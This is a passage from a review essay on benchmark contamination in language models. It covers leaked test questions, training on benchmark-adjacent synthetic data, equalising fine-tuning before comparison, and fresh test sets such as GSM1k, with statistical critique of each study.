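TrueDetective would have been poor at detecting a real improvement in reasoning. Olmo 3 scores about 28% on it, when random guessing gives about 24%, so the mysteries may be too hard for a model of this size even if its reasoning had improved. The standard error is also about 3 points, so the test would usually fail to detect a gain of 5. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, and even a model that had become much better at logic puzzles might not improve on it. Spiesberger and colleagues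 acknowledge both problems and recommend choosing a control in the same field on which the model already scores well above chance.

HumanEval was the only control that met this standard, and the gain carried over to it. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP problems raised the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%. That gain is about three standard errors and larger than the gain on MBPP itself. The training set had five new wordings of each task and several new solutions, with instructions to explain each line of code in a comment. Training on this material is decent programming practice, but some of it may also have duplicated HumanEval problems, since both benchmarks draw on the same pool of beginners' tasks. The improvement may therefore not be very broad, but it isn't shallow by the researchers' own definition. Qwen3 also improved a little on TrueDetective after training on MuSR duplicates.

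The label fits MuSR, though the evidence that nothing else improved is weak, and it doesn't fit MBPP. ZebraLogic scores hardly rose with semantic duplicates, so there is little gain to classify. The evidence is firmer that training on duplicates of some questions can raise scores on other questions from the same benchmark. A filter that deletes every duplicate of a test question therefore won't remove the inflation if the model still learns from the remaining data how that benchmark's questions work.

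Spiesberger and colleagues themselves raise one more objection, that if developers can train models on every common kind of task, users may not care whether the ability extends any further. A company that wants only short Python functions would be satisfied with a model that is good only at those. The objection is weaker when people treat a benchmark score as evidence of general reasoning, as they often do with puzzles and murder mysteries.

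### What later training does to leaked questions

Test questions may leak into the data early in pretraining, long before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, tracked the effects of such leaks through these later stages. They took four Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, and continued their pretraining on 25 billion tokens. In the contaminated versions, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of each GSM8K and MBPP test question, scattered throughout.

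The contaminated model's scores on the leaked tests jumped after exposure, then gradually fell until they were almost level with the clean model's. The gap reopened when both models were then trained on the benchmarks' official training questions, which contained no leaks. In nearly every case the contaminated model led by more than 2 points, and the largest lead was about 4. Traces of the leak evidently survived more than 20 billion tokens of other text, so a developer who checked only the pretrained model would have missed the leak.

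Later supervised fine-tuning on worked answers gave the contaminated models an advantage only on the leaked benchmarks. Reinforcement learning also gave them a smaller advantage on the clean ones, GSM-Plus for mathematics and HumanEval for programming. Kocyigit and Yildirim suggest that reinforcement learning turned some of the leaked material into usable skill. As model size increased, the excess gain on GSM8K over GSM-Plus grew with supervised fine-tuning but shrank with reinforcement learning.

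The evidence for this contrast is thin. GSM-Plus consists of altered GSM8K problems, so a model that remembers the originals might do better on it without having learned anything general. HumanEval is a better check. The gaps are also small. With GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, the 95% margin for a difference between two models scoring around 50% is nearly 4 points, and it is wider for MBPP. The reopened gap is credible because it appeared in both model families and on both tests, but the trend with size depends on only two models in each family. Because the leaked questions used exactly the same prompt as the final test, part of the broader gain may come from familiarity with that prompt.

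The number of copies also matters. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) included different numbers of copies of the MATH test in pretraining, then fine-tuned the models on MATH's training questions. It measured loss on the test, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the correct solutions. Fine-tuning lowered the loss when there were fewer than ten copies and had no effect when there were ten. With more than ten, it raised the loss, probably because the new material disturbed solutions that the model had memorised word for word. A heavily contaminated model can therefore appear to get worse at a test after training on relevant material.

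### Looking for leaks without the training data

Outsiders usually can't search a model's training data, so they look for traces of test questions in its behaviour. Occasionally these are obvious. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reproduces a response in which ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answers one multiple-choice question, then writes out the test's next questions in order, with their options and correct answers. Of the next 15 questions, 14 match the test completely.

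A model trained on rewordings wouldn't do this, as Yang and colleagues point out, so the absence of such behaviour proves little. Other detectors check whether a model gives test questions suspiciously high probabilities, but *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) cites evidence that such signals may become much less informative at the scale of pretraining. *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models that reason at length before answering. It found that most detectors did little better than guessing when contamination came at the end of training, because the models had also become more confident about similar questions they had never seen.

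## Training on the kind of task a benchmark sets

A developer can train a model for a benchmark without showing it any of the questions, even in reworded form. For example, the developer could have a teacher model write a million short word problems about shopping, cooking and wages, each with a few small whole numbers, several steps of arithmetic and a single number as the answer. This description also fits GSM8K, but every problem could be new. Benchmark-adjacent data is synthetic data of this kind, which resembles a benchmark's questions in subject, format and pattern of solution without containing them.

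Decontamination can't remove benchmark-adjacent data because that data contains no test questions to match. Corrections for leaked questions don't help either. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* proposes an "Anti-Hack score", the benchmark score recalculated with every leaked question marked wrong. A model trained on the million stories would keep its full score, however much that training had raised it.

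### Why it is hard to call this cheating

Machine learning researchers generally agree that test questions don't belong in training data, but not on whether models should practice on similar problems. The GSM8K benchmark comes with an official training set for developers to use. And because people use chatbots mainly to get answers, a developer who fills the training data with questions and answers may be trying to serve users rather than raise a test score.

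In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use the broader term "training on the test task" for choosing training data using knowledge of the kind of task a benchmark sets, but without using its questions. The developers of Qwen and Olmo 1.7 included instructions with replies in their pretraining data. The StableLM 2 team rewrote some of its pretraining text to look more like question answering. The Gemma and Llama 3 teams chose their data mixtures partly by checking benchmark results. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say none of this is malpractice and treat it as acceptable or at least unavoidable.

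"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compares training a model on the kind of task a benchmark sets to training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, and people argued about whether that was fair. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

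In *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues are more critical. They call training on benchmark-adjacent data "benchmaxxing" and treat it as a failure that standard decontamination misses. The two positions are compatible, because a developer can follow every rule and still publish a score that readers misinterpret by comparing it with the score of a model that wasn't trained on such data.

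### A comparison with training on the test itself

Thankaraj and colleagues trained models of several sizes under controlled conditions to compare benchmark-adjacent data with the test set itself. They measured the effect with an Inflation Score, which they define in words. In symbols, it is:

$$\text{Inflation Score} = (B_a - H_a) - (B_0 - H_0)$$

Here *B* is accuracy on the benchmark and *H* is accuracy on a held-out set that tests the same capability. The subscript *a* marks the model trained with the added data, and 0 marks the same model trained without it. The formula is the gap formula for inflation with the best possible reference model, which differs only in the suspect data.

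The Inflation Score also equals the gain on the benchmark minus the gain on the held-out set. If the added data raises a model's accuracy by 25 points on the benchmark and 8 points on the held-out set, its score is 17.

Thankaraj and colleagues found that benchmark-adjacent data can inflate a benchmark score as much as training directly on the test set. If that is typical, developers who remove every leaked question may have solved only half of the problem. But the paper's abstract omits the effect sizes, the names of the models, and the amount of each kind of data they trained on. The effect of contamination was about 4 points at most after further training in Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment, but 67 points in Yang and colleagues' most extreme case. Benchmark-adjacent data could therefore inflate scores slightly or enormously and still match the effect of test-set training.

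The Inflation Score also depends on the held-out set, as Spiesberger and colleagues' MuSR experiment shows. For the model trained on retold mysteries, the score would be about zero if the held-out set were the unseen half of the benchmark, and about 19 if it were the related test TrueDetective. Thankaraj and colleagues describe their held-out set as matched in capability, but they don't say in the abstract how much its questions differ in style from the benchmark's.

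Thankaraj and colleagues also built Factory-GSM, a version of GSM8K that keeps the structure of each solution but changes the setting. The question about a baker's 6 trays of 12 rolls might become one about a plant that packs 6 crates with 12 valves each and ships 50 valves. Models trained on benchmark-adjacent data did substantially worse on Factory-GSM, which they take as a sign that the models had learned shortcuts specific to the benchmark.

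If scores fall when only the story changes, the model must have relied partly on the story, perhaps on objects and phrases that are common in GSM8K. A model that had learned only to multiply the first two numbers and subtract the third would still get the valve problem right, so a model that had learned nothing but such recipes could pass Factory-GSM. Unfamiliar vocabulary might also make the problems harder for every model. A fair test would compare the drop with that of models trained without the added data, but the abstract gives neither figure.

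Thankaraj and colleagues also audited 46 open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) and report similar patterns. This audit bears most directly on published scores, but it is also the hardest part of the work to interpret from the abstract, which doesn't list the models. Outsiders also lack a copy of each released model trained without the suspect data, so they can't calculate the Inflation Score as defined.

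### Searching by gradient instead of meaning

Thankaraj and colleagues found that gradient similarity detected this kind of training better than embeddings did, though imperfectly. A training item's gradient is the list of parameter changes that would make its text more probable. The usual measure of similarity between two gradients, *g* and *h*, is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{g \cdot h}{\lVert g \rVert \, \lVert h \rVert}$$

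The result is 1 if the two items push the parameters in the same direction and 0 if the directions are unrelated. Two texts can have similar gradients without sharing any words or even a topic.

In an experiment in *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026), the type of text affected gradients far more than its subject did. The experiment compared synthetic questions and synthetic documents based on two collections, one for testing comprehension of long passages and the other made up of medical cases. Questions from the two collections had an average gradient similarity of at least 0.94, despite their different subjects, while questions and documents from the same collection scored at most 0.26.

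Benchmark-adjacent data shares a benchmark's format, among other things, so it makes sense that gradients would detect it. They could also produce many false positives. For example, question-and-answer data for training a medical assistant might look very similar to practice for a reading test by this measure. The comparison used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, so the figures may differ for larger models.

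Embeddings can fail in the opposite direction. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026), fine-tuning a model on text generated by a Qwen model raised its GSM8K score. The researchers split this text by its similarity to the closest GSM8K question, using a cutoff of 0.35, and trained a separate model on each part. The two models improved almost identically. Either the gain had nothing to do with resemblance to GSM8K, or it came from a kind of resemblance that embeddings don't measure. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but it suggests that a higher benchmark score alone isn't enough to conclude that a synthetic dataset imitates the benchmark.

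### Older and newer models at equal computation

Hardt has since written a book on benchmarks and regards them as broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). To correct for training on the test task, he and his colleagues propose giving every model the same large amount of additional training on that task before comparing them, because they can't find out how much each model has already had.

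Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues started with 56 models that had only been pretrained, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided the models at November 2023, because developers' reports from about that time began to mention practices such as including instructions in pretraining. To compare models trained with similar amounts of computation, they estimated each model's training computation as six times its parameters times its training tokens. By this estimate, Llama 3 8B (8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens) took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, close to the roughly 8.4 × 10²³ for Llama 2 70B (70 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens).

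They then fitted this equation to the scores:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

*A* is accuracy, *r* is the score from guessing, and *C* is computation. Accuracy stays at the guessing level until log *C* reaches *c*ₑ, then rises with slope α. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of newer models at equal computation. The last term, ε, is random noise.

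The newer models scored 7.3 points higher than the older ones on MMLU and 19.1 points higher on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model for three passes on the same data. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics problems from two public collections, MetaMathQA and Orca-Math. After fine-tuning, the difference between newer and older models was about half a point on each test and not statistically significant. The older models had improved much more, and some of them had started at the level of guessing.

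To check the method, they deliberately created a difference between models. They fine-tuned a copy of each large enough older model for a single pass and compared the copies with the originals. Then they gave both groups the full preparation. The table shows the size of the gap in points, ignoring its direction where the gap is too small to distinguish from zero.

| Comparison | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
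| Newer and older models, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| Newer and older models, after equal preparation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned copies and originals | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| Fine-tuned copies and originals, after equal preparation | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A single pass of training on the test task produced a lead like the one newer models had, and equal preparation removed it. Such training could therefore explain all of the newer models' advantage, but this doesn't prove that it does, because other improvements might produce a lead of the same size.

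### What the newer models had learned

Changing the question format gives more direct evidence. MMLU gives the model four lettered options to choose from. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag usually use a cloze format, in which the prompt doesn't list the options. The tester measures the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice.

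In the cloze format, newer and older models differed by 0.1 points on ARC-Challenge and 1.2 on HellaSwag, and neither difference was significant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then rewrote both tests in MMLU's format, and the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. Putting MMLU in cloze format shrank the newer models' lead on it from about 7 points to less than 1.

Leaked questions don't easily explain these results, because a model that had memorised the answers to ARC-Challenge should have an advantage in either format. The results also count against the idea that newer models knew more, since both formats require the same facts. The newer models' advantage was mostly in choosing from a list of lettered options, which small models often do badly because they tend to choose "A". The gain looks like what coaching research calls format familiarity.

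Equal preparation also changed comparisons between developers. Before this preparation, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models appeared clearly better than Meta's Llama 2 models, and Pythia, a family of research models, scored no better than guessing at any size. Afterward, all three families followed much the same trend. The gain since November 2023 in the best scores for a given amount of training computation shrank to about a sixth. Newer models still had a practical advantage because many were small for the computation used to train them. Llama 3 8B nearly matched Llama 2 70B with about a ninth of the parameters, which makes it much cheaper to run.

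Low scores can mislead too. Without extra practice, the older models began to score above chance on MMLU at around 10²² training operations, roughly the scale of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. After training on 64,000 practice questions, they began to do so at about 6 × 10²⁰, the scale of a model with 410 million parameters. Researchers use the term "emergence" for the sudden appearance of an ability at some scale, but much of the apparent jump here came from smaller models' lack of practice with this kind of test.

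### Equal preparation across many benchmarks

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026). They fine-tuned every model separately on each benchmark's training set, which produced 1,464 models, and ranked the models on each test.

Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two benchmarks' rankings as the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Average agreement rose from 0.52 before preparation to 0.76 after it. If there are no ties, two benchmarks on average put 76% of model pairs in the same order before preparation and 88% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, it rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

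Agreement alone doesn't show that the new rankings are right, because fine-tuning itself might have produced the order. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured how well each model predicted text from 2025, written after the models' release. For models that had only been pretrained, the ranking on this measure before any fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings afterwards, with an average τ of 0.78. This is good evidence that fine-tuning revealed a difference that was already there. The average was only 0.51 for models already trained to follow instructions.

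Model size may also explain much of the agreement between rankings. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and after preparation a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%. That factor rose with the computation used in pretraining. If the rankings agree largely because they put big models above small ones, they are little help to someone choosing between two models of the same size. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning had behaved oddly, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models, so the reported agreement covers only benchmarks on which the method works.

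Many benchmarks have no training set. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, prepared models without one, using two stages of reinforcement learning. A model first practises on a single problem with a known answer, which teaches it what an answer should look like. It then answers each benchmark question 32 times and receives a reward for each answer that matches its most common one. It never sees the correct answers to those questions. When Wang and Heckel trained models on half of a benchmark, the models scored nearly the same on both halves.

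They applied the two stages to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and to versions that other researchers had fine-tuned to reason better. The fine-tuned versions led the original by an average of 27 points in published scores, but this lead almost vanished after all the models had gone through both stages. A small Llama model's score on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark rose from 0.6% to 40.5%, and its fine-tuned version's lead fell from 49.4 points to 5.8. One worked answer can't teach a model that much mathematics, so the original model must already have been able to solve many of these problems. Differences in testing may explain part of the change, because many of the scores from before the two stages were taken from other papers.

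DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept its advantage. Its developers had trained it on the reasoning of a much stronger teacher, and Wang and Heckel suggest that such distillation can produce lasting improvements in reasoning, beyond familiarity with the task. Their comparison probably understates the model's lead, because they limited answers to 3,072 tokens and models of this type tend to reason at length. This is only one model line, but it is a counterexample to the idea that all gains from synthetic data disappear once every model has been trained on the kind of task being tested.

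### What equal preparation can hide

The main difficulty is that practice may teach the skill as well as the format. Suppose newer models were better at GSM8K because their training data had taught them arithmetic. Giving the older models 600,000 mathematics problems, about 200 million tokens, would teach them arithmetic too. The gap would close as it did, even though the newer models had been more capable on release. Equal scores after preparation therefore show that the older models could catch up with little extra training, but not that they were equally capable to begin with.

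This objection is much stronger for GSM8K than for MMLU. The MMLU preparation data came from other tests and contained about 30 million tokens, which is very little for teaching the facts of dozens of academic subjects. The cloze results, which involved no fine-tuning, also suggest that format explains the newer models' lead on MMLU. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues have no equivalent check in another format for GSM8K. Most of the newer models' lead on MMLU was probably familiarity with multiple-choice questions, while their 19-point lead on GSM8K was probably a mixture of familiarity and real skill, in unknown proportions.

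Equal preparation also requires that more practice eventually stops helping. Otherwise, a model that began with more practice would still be ahead after every model received the same additional amount. Older models caught up, which is some evidence that they had reached the point where practice stops helping, but this assumption is supposed to help explain that same result.

Fine-tuning can damage a model. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2 models and four others, accuracy fell at first, and they had to repeat the fine-tuning with smaller adjustments to the parameters. All of the affected models were newer ones, so poor fine-tuning could have erased the newer models' real lead over older ones. To check this on MMLU, the researchers chose the best fine-tuning setting for each newer model and left the older models' settings unchanged. The estimated lead moved only from −0.5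 to +0.5 points, so poor fine-tuning doesn't explain the MMLU result.

The choice of practice data is a more serious problem. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four public datasets, and its accuracy on the MATH problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. If an evaluator's data suits one model better than another, the adjustment could create a new bias as large as the one it was meant to remove. With their own method, accuracy varied by less than a point when they changed the single worked problem. But the method relies on agreement between answers, which doesn't work well for programs, and it can fail badly, as when a model trained without the first stage learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time on a test of medical diagnosis.

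Computing time also limits the method. Preparing the 56 models took about 10,000 hours on high-end processors, and testing them took 400. In Wang and Heckel's trial on GSM8K, testing with ordinary fine-tuning took 32 times as long as testing alone, and testing with their method took 6.6 times as long.

The largest gap is closed models, which outsiders can't fine-tune unless the developer offers a suitable service. Zhang and colleagues reply that the fault lies with the provider, and that scientists need models they can fine-tune. This is a fair complaint, but it doesn't help anyone interpret a leading commercial model's score. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) also point out, in an earlier version of their paper, that private practice data would be difficult to correct for. If a developer has paid experts to write thousands of tasks like those in a benchmark, an evaluator may have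 nothing comparable to give the other models.

### Whether readiness is the capability

One response is that users don't care about a model's potential. Someone who wants a contract summarised benefits from a model that has practised summarising contracts, and gains nothing from another model that would be just as good after fine-tuning. On this view, developers should train on every common kind of task. If they succeed, few requests will be unfamiliar, and being ready for a task is the same as being capable of it.

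Proponents of equal preparation accept much of this. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ask why knowledge of the tasks a model will face shouldn't inform its training, and note that a specialist model may be the better choice for work such as labelling legal documents. Zhang and colleagues say testing a model as released is still the right way to judge whether it is ready for use. They recommend equal preparation for people choosing a model to adapt.

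The view works best when the benchmark and the job are nearly the same, which they often aren't. Few people need a computer to pick a letter from a list of four, yet that skill accounted for most of the newer models' lead on MMLU. Zhang and colleagues add that even benchmarks for the same skill rank models differently, and that no benchmark captures every detail of an application. A buyer who picks the model with the best score on the most relevant test may therefore be picking the one trained on that test's format. Factory-GSM is a clearer example, because the arithmetic stayed the same and the models trained on the benchmark's kind of task still did substantially worse.

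Sculley and colleagues object to the goal itself. They argue that for models like these, generalization should mean doing well on tasks that are entirely new to the model, a standard they base on common-sense ideas of human intelligence. A company that uses a model to process invoices may not need such a demanding standard. It matters when people cite a benchmark score as evidence of reasoning in general, or rely on a model for work its developers didn't foresee.

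A model that has practised thousands of different tasks may learn methods that carry over to others. But developers can't tell from its scores on the practised tasks whether this has happened. They would need to test it on a kind of task that was left out of training, which is harder to find when the training covers more tasks.

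## Testing models on new and altered questions

Outsiders rarely know which kinds of task a developer left out of training, but they can write questions that no model has seen, alter old ones, or wait for a contest whose problems haven't been written yet. A drop in the score may mean the model depended on the old questions, or only that the new ones are harder.

### How to match an old test

In 2024 the data company Scale AI paid people to write GSM1k, a private counterpart to GSM8K (Zhang, Da and colleagues, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took the same number of steps to solve. Writers weren't allowed to paraphrase the examples or use a chatbot.

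The writers produced 2,108 problems. A second person solved each one without seeing the intended answer, and the team dropped every problem where the two answers differed. After a final audit, 1,375 remained. The answers to these problems tended to be slightly larger numbers than GSM8K's, and large numbers are harder for models, so the team discarded problems until the answers in the two sets were similar in magnitude. The remaining 1,205 problems cost about $180,000 in total, or $150 each.

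The team also checked how well the two sets matched, using people who hadn't written any of the problems. Shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In timed 15-minute rounds, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. This suggests that GSM1k is no harder, but the trial was small. If the two rounds were independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.4 problems, so the trial could easily have missed a 10% difference in pace.

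As another check on whether the two tests are equally hard, the team tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX, which are too old to have trained on GSM8K. Each model scored about the same on both tests, but neither solved more than about 6% of either, which is too low to show whether one test is harder.

### Difficulty and chance

A harder new test widens the gap between a model's public and new scores, while an easier one narrows it and can hide inflation. If 5 points of a model's public score are inflation but the new test is 2 points easier, the gap will be only 3 points.

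How much a model's score drops on harder questions also depends on how good the model is. In the logistic model that test designers often use, an increase in difficulty that lowers a score of 50% to 45% lowers a score of 90% to 88%. A strong model can therefore show a small gap partly because its score is near the top of the scale, so the fairest comparison is between models with similar scores.

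Chance adds a further error. If a model's true rate of success is *p* on both tests, and the tests have *n*₁ and *n*₂ questions, the standard error of the gap is:

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n_1} + \frac{p(1-p)}{n_2}}$$

With 1,000 questions in each test, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is 1.8 points for a model that solves 80% and 2.2 points for one that solves 50%. The 95% margins are about 3.5 and 4.4 points. A 3-point gap in one model is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, and tests of this size are more informative about groups of models.

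### What GSM1k found

The results are dated, since every model in the study is from 2024 or earlier, but they include several models trained heavily on synthetic text. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved, as reported in the study's final version. Because of rounding, a gap may differ by a tenth of a point from the difference between the percentages shown.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap |
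|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd (built on Mistral 7B) | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 |
| Phi-3-medium (128k version) | 86.9 | 82.5 | 4.4 |
| Phi-3-mini (4k version) | 78.8 | 74.8 | 4.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 59.1 | 55.7 | 3.5 |
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 87.2 | 84.6 | 2.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 55.2 | 54.4 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 |

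The largest gap, 8.0 points, was for Yi-6B-Chat, a small Chinese model. All six Phi models did worse on GSM1k, by an average of 3.8 points. So did nine of the ten models released by the French company Mistral, whose average gap was 2.3 points. Only one of the ten Mistral gaps is statistically significant on its own. The pattern is still some evidence, but weaker than nine independent results would be, because models from one developer tend to share training data.

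Of the 63 models, 17 had a positive gap of more than 1.96 standard errors and 2 had a negative gap that large. Chance would produce one or two in each direction. Unless GSM1k is harder than the original test, some of the 17 must have had inflated scores. The results for Claude 3 Opus, Mistral Large and Llama 2 count against GSM1k being harder.

Llama 2 70B makes a good reference model for phi-2 because the two had almost the same score on GSM8K. Subtracting Llama's gap from phi-2's leaves about 5.5 points of inflation, with a standard error of nearly 3. Phi-2 still solved half of the new problems, only 4 points below Llama, which has 25 times as many parameters. Zhang, Da and colleagues stress that an overfitted model isn't necessarily bad at reasoning, only worse than its benchmark score implies.

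The leading commercial models had almost no gap. Zhang, Da and colleagues suggest that the models' developers may have been more careful about contamination, or that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems in general even if it has seen the test. They lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned data for that model alone. A ceiling on scores explains part of the result for GPT-4o, but not for Mistral Large, which scored about the same as Phi-3-medium on GSM8K.

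All these gaps depend on the prompt. The standard prompt gives the model five worked examples from GSM8K's training set before each question. When the team used examples from elsewhere and a slightly different answer format, the average gap fell to 2.3 points for the Phi models and 0.9 for Mistral's. Examples from GSM8K may help a model recall GSM8K material, as the May 2024 version of the study proposes, but the format can also distort a gap. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model solved 19% of GSM8K with the standard prompt and 76% with the alternative, and its gap went from −3.1 points to +6.4.

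Because its writers set out to copy GSM8K's style, GSM1k has the same limitation as the parallel form in the school study by Koretz and colleagues. A small gap between a model's GSM8K and GSM1k scores doesn't show that the model can handle arithmetic in an unfamiliar form.

GSM1k can no longer serve even its original purpose for new models. Scale AI's research arm, Scale Labs, lists the GSM1k leaderboard as deprecated since January 2025, and the company's *gsm1k* test file is now on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data.

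### Why one study reports both 13% and 8%

Many summaries, including the Scale Labs page for the paper, give a maximum drop of 13%, which comes from the May 2024 version. The version presented at the NeurIPS conference gives 8%. Between the two versions, the team cut the test from 1,250 problems to 1,205. They also raised the answer limit from 256 tokens to 1,000 because the shorter limit stopped some models before they finished their reasoning.

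The longer limit probably accounts for most of the difference. Math-Shepherd had the largest gap in May, at 13.4 points, and its GSM1k score later rose from 61.1% to 75.4%. Even if the model had failed all 45 of the dropped problems, removing them would have raised its score by only 2.3 points. Its score on GSM8K, which hadn't changed, rose by 8 points. The team may also have replaced some GSM1k problems, so the exact share due to the longer limit is uncertain.

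Phi-3-mini's gap shrank from 9.8 points to 4.0 and Mixtral 8x22B Instruct's from 9.9 to 2.6, while phi-2's barely changed. Much of what looked like overfitting in May was evidently caused by a fault in the test conditions. If a model writes longer answers to unfamiliar problems, a tight limit on answer length will cut off more answers on the new test and widen the gap.

### Signs of memorisation

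If leaked questions caused the gaps, models with larger gaps should find the text of GSM8K less surprising. Zhang, Da and colleagues tested this with the average log-probability that a model assigns to each character of the test:

$$\frac{1}{c} \sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here *c* is the number of characters, *x*ᵢ is a token and *x*₍<ᵢ₎ is all the text before it. A higher value means the text was more predictable to the model, as it would be if the model had trained on it.

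Higher values did go with larger gaps, but the strength of the relation is less clear because the paper gives 0.36 both as the rank correlation and as its square. The *p*-value of 0.03 and a second measure of rank agreement, at 0.29, fit a correlation of 0.36 much better than one of 0.6. That correlation is modest and leaves most of the variation in gaps unexplained.

Some models did not fit the trend. Mixtral 8x22B had the lowest log-probability and its fine-tuned version had the highest, but their gaps were similar. The Llemma models had a high log-probability but almost no gap, even though their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Math-Shepherd had a large gap and a fairly low log-probability. It was trained partly with a reward model, a program that scores each step of a solution and was itself trained on synthetic data. Zhang, Da and colleagues suspect that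 the scores taught Math-Shepherd the correct reasoning for GSM8K problems even if the problems never appeared in the data. They also suggest that developers may have collected data resembling the benchmark, or kept whichever saved version of a model scored best on it.

### A contest held after training

Microsoft's developers also tested phi-4 on problems from the November 2024 American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), which were published after the team had collected all of the model's training data. The AMC are the first stage of selection for the Mathematical Olympiad in the United States, and more than 150,000 students enter each year. According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report*, every rival model in the comparison also came out before the problems did, so none of them could have trained on them.

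The four exam papers contain 78 different multiple-choice questions. A correct answer earns 6 points, a blank 1.5 and a wrong answer nothing, for a maximum of 150 per paper. Phi-4 averaged more than 89 points, or about 15 correct answers out of 25 if it left no blanks. It beat models of its own size and much larger ones. QwQ, an Alibaba model that has more than twice as many parameters and reasons at length before answering, averaged 124.5.

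The team tested three candidate versions of phi-4 and knew the scores of two before choosing the third. All three scored above 89, so the choice can't have mattered much. The small number of questions matters more. Asking each question ten times reduces the luck in a model's answers, but not the luck in which 78 questions the contest included. That alone could give the score a standard error of up to about 8 points when used to predict results on future contests.

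Abdin and colleagues conclude that phi-4's high score on the MATH benchmark isn't the result of overfitting or contamination. The November contest is good evidence against leaked answers, because a model that had only memorised MATH would have done badly on it. It is much weaker evidence against preparation for a type of problem. MATH draws on past American competitions, including the AMC, and such contests repeat the same kinds of question about remainders, counting and triangles year after year. A new contest may even include a problem with the same solution as an older one. The November contest is therefore another parallel form, and a model trained on many contest problems should do well on it.

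Testing whether the ability extends beyond contest mathematics requires fresh questions in other styles. LiveBench covers mathematics, programming, reasoning, language, data analysis and instruction following, and regularly replaces its questions to keep them fresh.

| Model | MATH | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 80.4 | 47.6 |
| Phi-3 (14 billion parameters) | 44.6 | 28.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 (14 billion parameters) | 75.6 | 46.6 |
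| GPT-4o | 74.6 | 57.6 |

Phi-4 leads its teacher, GPT-4o, by about 6 points on MATH and trails it by 10 on LiveBench. It scores much higher than phi-3 on both tests, so a large part of its improvement carries over to newer questions. Its lead over Qwen shrinks from nearly 5 points on MATH to 1 on LiveBench, probably mostly because phi-4 is worse at following instructions, which is one of LiveBench's six categories. If phi-4 trailed Qwen by as much in that category as it did on IFEval, its average lead in the other five would be about 4 points.

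Refreshing a test gets more expensive as models improve. *The Benchmark Ceiling*, a working paper by Esposito and Zhang (2026), represents a question's value by two factors. One is greatest when the question's difficulty is close to the ability of the best models, and the other falls as developers or their models become familiar with the question. Old questions lose value in both ways. Useful replacements then require rarer experts, and the paper assumes that cost rises ever more steeply with difficulty. It doesn't measure this directly, and its evidence on pay comes from a company that supplies such experts. Still, a GSM1k problem cost $150, and few people could write a problem that challenges a leading model of 2026 for that price.

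### Changing the numbers, names or wording

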